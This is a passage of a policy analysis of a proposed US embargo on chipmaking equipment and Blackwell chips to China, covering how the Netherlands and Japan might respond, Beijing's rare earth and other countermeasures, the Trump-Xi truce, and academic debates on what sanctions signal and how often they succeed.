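**Aligning** with the embargo would cost the Netherlands much of the €5 billion to €7 billion that Morningstar identified, at least until ASML finds other buyers. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML, and CSIS says that disrupting them during a worldwide shortage would raise memory prices for European and American data centres too. Beijing would also have a clear reason to retaliate against the Netherlands or Japan.

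The main benefit for the Dutch government is control over the rules and licences, since MATCH accepts foreign rules that have the same practical effect as American ones. The Dutch might, for example, offer to restrict immersion scanners and servicing at advanced fabs but ask to keep routine repairs elsewhere. American officials would then have to decide whether the effect was close enough to that of their own rules.

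An allied government can resist by refusing to change its own rules, but it can't easily protect its companies from American rules. ASML makes about 80% of its sales outside China, and its EUV machines, which it doesn't sell to China, depend on light sources from San Diego. ASML would be reckless to endanger that business to keep its Chinese customers. In 2018, when American pressure was much weaker, it left Fujian Jinhua within days.

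The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. In 2018 it extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but Total, Maersk and others left Iran because they had more to lose in the United States. The EU's newer anti-coercion law allows tariffs and other countermeasures. But the European Commission may take four months to examine a case, and member states have at least another eight weeks to decide, so the process could easily outlast the 150 days.

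Europe has some leverage. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona fabs all need ASML's machines, so Washington can't cripple ASML without damaging its own plans. But it could bar Cymer's light sources from machines bound for China and leave the rest of ASML's business alone.

Resistance by allies would also put companies in legal trouble in China. IO+ reports that under decrees Beijing adopted this year, a foreign company could face severe penalties for breaking a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. If ASML stopped repairing a Chinese fab's scanners because BIS told it to, it might break Chinese law. A Dutch export rule might give it a better defence, since countries ordinarily control exports from their own territory. This gives ASML another reason to prefer alignment if the bill passes, however much it dislikes both.

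ASML could try to remove US parts from its machines, but it has published no schedule for doing so. Some parts would clearly be easier to replace than others. Gigaphoton already makes light sources that work with ASML's scanners, but it would have to expand to replace Cymer's in large numbers, since ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025. ASML also makes important modules in Wilton, Connecticut. Moving that work to Europe would require a new production line and a lot of testing, which would probably take years. Even then, the modules might count as products of American technology.

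Tokyo Electron could replace American parts more easily, because Japanese companies such as Ebara, Horiba and Daihen make pumps, gas-flow controllers and power generators. Its customers would still need to check that each altered machine gave the same results, but some of the simpler machines might be ready within a year or two.

The chips inside the machines are much harder to replace, because almost all of them come from fabs that use American equipment. If the final bill keeps the House texts' presumption about embedded chips, for many years it won't be practical for toolmakers to avoid US controls by removing American parts. If negotiators have dropped the presumption, Japanese toolmakers could avoid the controls much sooner than ASML.

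Even a slow redesign could hurt American suppliers. A company that has developed a European or Japanese substitute for an American part to serve its Chinese customers may decide to use it in all its products, as satellite makers began to do after 1999. American parts makers would then lose orders for products sold outside China too, and Washington would lose some of its power to enforce the next control.

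The Netherlands and Japan therefore seem most likely to align with the US, probably through rules somewhat narrower than MATCH. Both governments might complain loudly and then adopt such rules, because otherwise they would leave BIS in control of the policy. Chinese retaliation could change their decision.

### Beijing's countermeasures

China has repeatedly answered new controls with restrictions on materials, and more recently with restrictions on companies.

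| When | American or allied step | Chinese response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The controls stayed |
| December 2024 | New US rules on equipment and HBM | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | The controls stayed |
| April 2025 | New US tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths | Tariff truce; the US later lifted new limits on chip design software |
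| September–October 2025 | The Affiliates Rule | Much wider rare earth controls | The US suspended the rule |
| October 2025 | Dutch intervention at Nexperia | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory | The Dutch suspended their order |
| August 2026 | Restrictions by US telecoms and homeland security agencies | Tighter controls on drone parts; action against seven US entities | No American reversal reported |

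China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and power chips. But the quantities are small, and American buyers could draw on stocks or buy through other countries. In November 2025, Beijing suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States for a year but kept the licensing requirement.

Beijing's restrictions on rare earth exports were far more effective. Carmakers use rare earth magnets in motors, brakes and steering, and many kept few in stock. Ford had to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because of a magnet shortage.

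In October 2025 Beijing went further and copied the American method. It said it would require licences even for some products made abroad, if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It would also review applications case by case when the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China paused the new controls for a year and Washington paused the Affiliates Rule.

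The Netherlands separately faced similar pressure from China in the same month. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars, often costing only a few cents each, and sends most of them to China for packaging. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers to block decisions by Nexperia's management, partly under American pressure related to the Affiliates Rule, according to CSIS. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda had to shut down production in Mexico, and other carmakers warned that they might follow. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. Any Dutch minister considering a ban on servicing scanners will remember the episode.

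China has also restricted purchases of American chips. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. In 2025 regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. These measures cost American companies money and helped Chinese chipmakers, but they put little pressure on Washington to loosen its AI chip controls, because Washington was already reluctant to let China buy such chips.

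So far Beijing has answered MATCH with new legal powers and warnings. In April 2026 its commerce ministry said the legislation would "severely disrupt" the international economic order and promised to protect Chinese companies, but named no specific measure. That month the government issued regulations on supply-chain security, which more than 15 agencies will help enforce, according to The Next Web. Other new regulations allow countermeasures against foreign laws that Beijing considers unlawfully extraterritorial. In July, after the chip bills were added to the Senate's defence package, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned against "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

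China's treatment of Japan suggests what it could do to an ally that aligned with the embargo. In June it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list (China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026)). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of dichlorosilane, a chemical that fabs use to form thin films. Japan leads the world in the purest grades (Chan and Yamaguchi's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026)), so the measure also raises costs for Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing was evidently prepared to accept.

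### Which threats changed American policy

The rare earth controls are the only Chinese countermeasure that may well have changed American export controls, and their effect was limited. Washington lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences. But it had imposed those restrictions only in May, while complaining that Beijing was too slow to approve shipments, so it may have intended from the start to trade them away. H20 sales resumed at about the same time. Lutnick linked this to the magnet deal, though Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for the sales.

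The Affiliates Rule is a clearer case of Beijing's leverage. Washington had presented the rule as closing a serious loophole, then suspended it about six weeks after issuing it. But Beijing has been more successful at stopping new controls than at removing existing ones. The United States kept the 2022 controls on AI chips and equipment, and still didn't let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

Washington has still added some controls during the truce. In April 2026 BIS restricted supplies to Chinese chipmakers, and in November it issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen. Even China's August countermeasures were narrow. A commerce ministry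 spokesperson described them that way while threatening more if Washington added restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

MATCH would probably test this restraint. Cutting off parts and repairs for working fabs would do China more immediate harm than the Affiliates Rule, so Beijing would have more reason to stop rare earth exports again. A deal would also be harder to reach, because Trump can't simply suspend an act of Congress as he can a BIS rule. Beijing might therefore put more of its pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which would still be deciding what to do during the 150 days.

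### The truce after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. Both were warm in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An analyst at the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was much easier to show progress on farm trade.

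The truce was still in force in early December but was due to expire on 10 January 2027. China has extended its pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls to that date (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended, while still charging 10% (DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension*, 2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 other companies also remain on hold. In return, Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of measures against China's shipping industry.

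The first pause lasted a year, but this extension lasts only two months while the two sides negotiate a longer deal. Relations were worsening again by the end of November, when the United States warned businesses about some of China's new laws and Beijing accused it of interfering in China's internal affairs (People's Daily's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If Trump signs the defence bill at the end of the month with MATCH still in it, the truce will be due to expire ten days later, well before the allies' deadline in May.

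## What an embargo signals apart from what it stops

Supporters of the chip bills want them to send a message as well as stop shipments. Senator Andy Kim says the MATCH Act would send "a clear message to the world" (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Representative John Moolenaar said November's rule on remote access "sends a message to the CCP [Chinese Communist Party]" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

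MATCH would stop sales that are legal today, so the common criticism that sanctions only send messages seems wrong about it. That criticism fits the Blackwell ban better, although the ban would also limit which sales the president can allow. Both bills are weaker evidence of American resolve than their sponsors suggest, because American companies would lose few existing sales.

### Purposes other than changing the target's behaviour

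Much of the theory began with Rhodesia, whose white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, draws on interviews he did about two months later. Galtung doubted that hardship would bring the government down, but he thought sanctions could still have an "expressive function" by showing everyone that the sender disapproved. Nossal (1989) points out that Galtung had earlier used "expressive" for behaviour that merely releases tension. Unlike a signal, such behaviour can serve its purpose even if nobody notices it.

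In 1986 the political scientist James Lindsay listed five purposes of trade sanctions: compliance, subversion, deterrence, international symbolism, and domestic symbolism. He found that sanctions usually failed at the first three but could succeed as symbols. He argued that if Britain had not imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, most countries would have thought Britain approved of the new government.

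David Baldwin argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that governments should judge sanctions against the alternatives. In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, he applies this to the American grain embargo of 1980, imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Washington had already agreed to sell Moscow 25 million tons of grain that year, so "doing nothing" would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record. Dropping the chip bills now, after congressional leaders have published them, would also send a signal to Beijing and the allies.

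Baldwin also rejects the usual contrast between symbolic and practical sanctions. A sanction meant to change what another government believes has a practical aim, as does a warning shot across a ship's bow.

### The dispute over success rates

The best-known count of sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who judged that 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 had succeeded, or about 35%. In 1997 Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five as successes, which lowered the rate to about 4%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others and that the target had never made the demanded concession in eight. Six were trade disputes, which he didn't count as sanctions, and three were unclear.

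The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. In the exchange published with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (Pape 1998), Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, while Pape was asking whether they caused it. Sanctions could have contributed even in a case that force finally settled.

Both counts may also miss many successes. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede when threatened. Suppose Washington threatens 100 countries and 40 give in at once. It then imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of them give in. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although 52 of the 100 countries had conceded.

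These figures measure concessions, so they are little help in judging whether an embargo would hold back Chinese chipmaking. MATCH doesn't offer to lift the ban in exchange for anything from Beijing. The figures are more relevant to the Netherlands and Japan, because the bill does demand something from them. If Drezner is right, the threat to apply American rules to ASML and Tokyo Electron would work best if Washington never had to carry it out.

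Allies may also concede to sanctions more readily than rivals do. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that allies expect fewer future conflicts with the country imposing them, so they worry less that giving in will weaken them next time. Its examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

### Who pays for the signal

A government that wants others to believe it has to do something that a bluffer would not, because a bluffer can say the same things. Suppose a reputation for firmness is worth $10 billion to a government that really will hold out, but only $2 billion to one that will give way under pressure. Only the first would adopt a measure that costs it $5 billion, so adopting the measure shows that it is firm. Either government would adopt a free measure, so doing that would not show which kind it is. The political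 scientist James Fearon distinguished between taking such a loss at once and "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer a loss if one backs down later.

The December bills would cost American companies few current sales. Nvidia isn't allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China anyway, and no American company makes immersion scanners. Galtung noticed something similar in the boycott of Rhodesia. Countries that had traded less with Rhodesia boycotted it more completely.

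*Sanctioning South Africa*, a study of American, European and Japanese measures against apartheid, starts from the idea that competing domestic interest groups shape a country's sanctions. The defence bill gives this idea some support. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would also ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, a measure General Motors and Toyota lobbied for. By contrast, the Blackwell ban would last 18 months and MATCH would last five years. Congress seems more willing to make a ban last when companies selling in the United States want it.

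MATCH could still hurt Americans. It could lead Beijing to cut off rare earths again, and it is already causing a quarrel with the Dutch. Accepting those risks would show more resolve than giving up ASML's sales. But Washington backed down on the Affiliates Rule, so Beijing has good reason to test whether it would hold out this time. A statute would help because it constrains the president in a way that a BIS rule does not.

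Forcing Dutch and Japanese companies to bear the cost of an embargo mainly shows how much power Washington has over them. It gives little evidence of whether their governments would keep the ban if American pressure eased. If the Dutch government adopted a control willingly, that would be a stronger signal of allied unity, because the Dutch would be choosing to bear the cost. Galtung thought a skilful government could exploit the different motives of countries that failed to enforce sanctions fully, and Chinese state media are already quoting Dutch objections.

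The Blackwell ban's expiry date weakens the signal more than the five-year limit on the equipment restrictions does. The ban would end around the middle of 2028, when Trump would still have about half a year in office, and a Chinese AI company might be able to wait that long by using rented or domestic chips. A chipmaker can't wait five years for a scanner or a repair. The five-year limit might even help Washington a little, because ASML would have less reason to spend years removing American parts from its machines if it expected the restrictions to lapse.

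### What the four audiences have heard

An embargo signals to American voters that their representatives are tough on China. Hufbauer acknowledges in his entry for Econlib, an online economics library, that politicians sometimes use sanctions to posture at home. Many voters would probably welcome the message. In a 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, about seven in ten Americans favoured banning US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. But the survey came before the main chip controls, and people who support a ban when asked may not notice how their senator votes on chipmaking equipment. The sponsors' press releases show what they want voters to think, but don't show whether voters have heard it.

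Beijing is paying attention. Within days of reports that the bills would join the defence bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman objected to "inserting negative content about China" into it, Chow reports. But official complaints also take little effort, and Beijing makes them about many measures. Chinese companies' spending is better evidence. YMTC's early drive to replace American products and the fabs' stockpiling of scanners show that they believed years ago that they might lose access, so they would learn less from an embargo than its sponsors suppose.

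An embargo signals to allies that Washington will no longer wait for them. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado, says in a release from Senator Andy Kim's office that the MATCH bill would "hold our allies' feet to the fire". The Dutch seem to believe it, since they lobbied hard against the bill.

Companies provide the clearest evidence because they act on what they expect the rules to become. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that were not on any list, so the controls reduced trade that they had not banned. The suppliers may have feared that Washington would list more customers, or may have found China too much trouble. JP Morgan has lowered its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue before any vote on the final text.

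A signal can also frighten customers Washington didn't mean to target. Trade associations made this argument in a September letter reported by Roll Call. They had an interest in making it, but a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf might well prefer a chip that doesn't report its location to the US government.

### Is the December text mainly symbolic?

The Cato Institute's *Economic Sanctions* argues that the chief purpose of foreign policy sanctions is to send signals, and that this is why governments keep imposing them despite few tangible results. If that were true of the chip bills, they should be easy to announce and hard to enforce. They should also avoid disrupting trade that matters to anyone with influence in Congress. The December text has some of these features:

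| Feature | What it suggests | December text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Covers goods now sold to China | Material intent | Yes, several critical tools |
| Restricts servicing | Material intent | Licence required |
| Sets a deadline with consequences | Material intent | 150 days, then US rules for allied companies |
| Pays for enforcement | Material intent | No new money or staff reported |
| Bans goods no longer sold | Display | Yes, Blackwell chips |
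| Contains waivers or exemptions | Display | Foreign-owned fabs exempt; no waiver reported |
| Expires soon | Display | 18 months for chips, five years for equipment |

MATCH does fairly well on this test. It deals with repairs, which matter enormously to a fab but which few voters know about, so a bill written for show wouldn't need to include them. Its deadline is also shorter than the one the House committee approved in April. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs looks more like a favour to South Korean chipmakers than a way to make the ban meaningless. But the sponsors' April summary promised a national security waiver if negotiations with allies needed more time, and a generous waiver in the final text would weaken the deadline.

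The servicing rule is harder to judge, because its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants.

The lack of reported enforcement money is weaker evidence of symbolism than it seems, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mostly authorises defence programmes, and BIS gets its budget through a separate spending bill. A better test will be whether Congress gives BIS the $450 million it has requested for 2027. If members vote for three new sets of controls and then refuse to pay for the staff, the case that the controls are symbolic will be much stronger.

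The Blackwell ban does worse because nobody sells those chips to China, but it could still have an effect if someone might start. After the policy reversals over Nvidia's weaker chips, the ban would have some value for 18 months as protection against another reversal.

### How a public ban can help Beijing

Sanctions can strengthen the government they target. When Rhodesia was under sanctions, shops in its capital put up posters of determined men in uniform tightening their belts. Galtung (2006), in *Economic sanctions*, thought the sanctions also lowered the standing of the businessmen and professionals who opposed the government and raised that of farmers, who could feed the country. He saw a similar effect in Yugoslavia in the 1990s, where even the democratic opposition agreed with the government that the sanctions were unjust.

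Few Chinese consumers would notice a ban on scanners, so public anger probably matters less than arguments inside companies and ministries. Each time Washington announces a new ban, a fab manager who wants the best foreign machine has a weaker case against a colleague who wants to try a Chinese one. This matters only for goods that remain legal, where foreign suppliers may lose sales that Washington never meant to stop.

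The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about "addicted" developers insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Beijing had other reasons to favour Huawei, but his remark made it easier to act on them.

This effect has limits, since Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Making China spend more to achieve it may also be worth something to Washington. Baldwin borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man shoots at someone who has bought a bulletproof vest. Whether the bullet was a waste of money depends on what the vest cost. By that reasoning, the controls achieve something if they force China to spend tens of billions of dollars copying machines it could have bought. But unlike the buyer of the vest, China could later recover some of its spending by selling its machines to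 other countries.

BIS could avoid some of the publicity by writing privately to suppliers. That would give Chinese officials less to quote, but it would also do less to convince allies that the policy will last.

### Controls as bargaining chips

The administration has tried to use export controls both to hold back Chinese chipmaking and as leverage in negotiations, but a control gives leverage only if Washington is willing to lift it. Each time Beijing sees a control traded away, that weakens the effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese officials then have reason to look for more things to withhold, as they did with rare earths.

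Suspending the Affiliates Rule was a poor bargain in this respect. In return, Beijing paused rare earth controls that it had introduced after the rule, but it kept the licensing it had introduced in April. Washington had used a security rule as leverage to get back roughly to its position in September.

If Congress imposed the embargo by law, Trump could tell Xi that he has no power to allow Blackwell sales, which would protect him from pressure to concede them. He would also have less to offer. If the embargo stays whatever Beijing does, Beijing gains nothing by refraining from restricting rare earth exports, at least until the law is due to expire. Both governments would then bargain over renewal around the expiry dates in 2028 and 2031.

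Until Trump signs the defence bill, he can offer to veto it, though Congress might override him. By Drezner's logic, Beijing should be most willing to make concessions while the embargo is only a threat. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in December, possibly before Trump has signed the bill. MATCH's supporters would see little benefit in exchanging a veto for concessions, because they want China to go without the machines.
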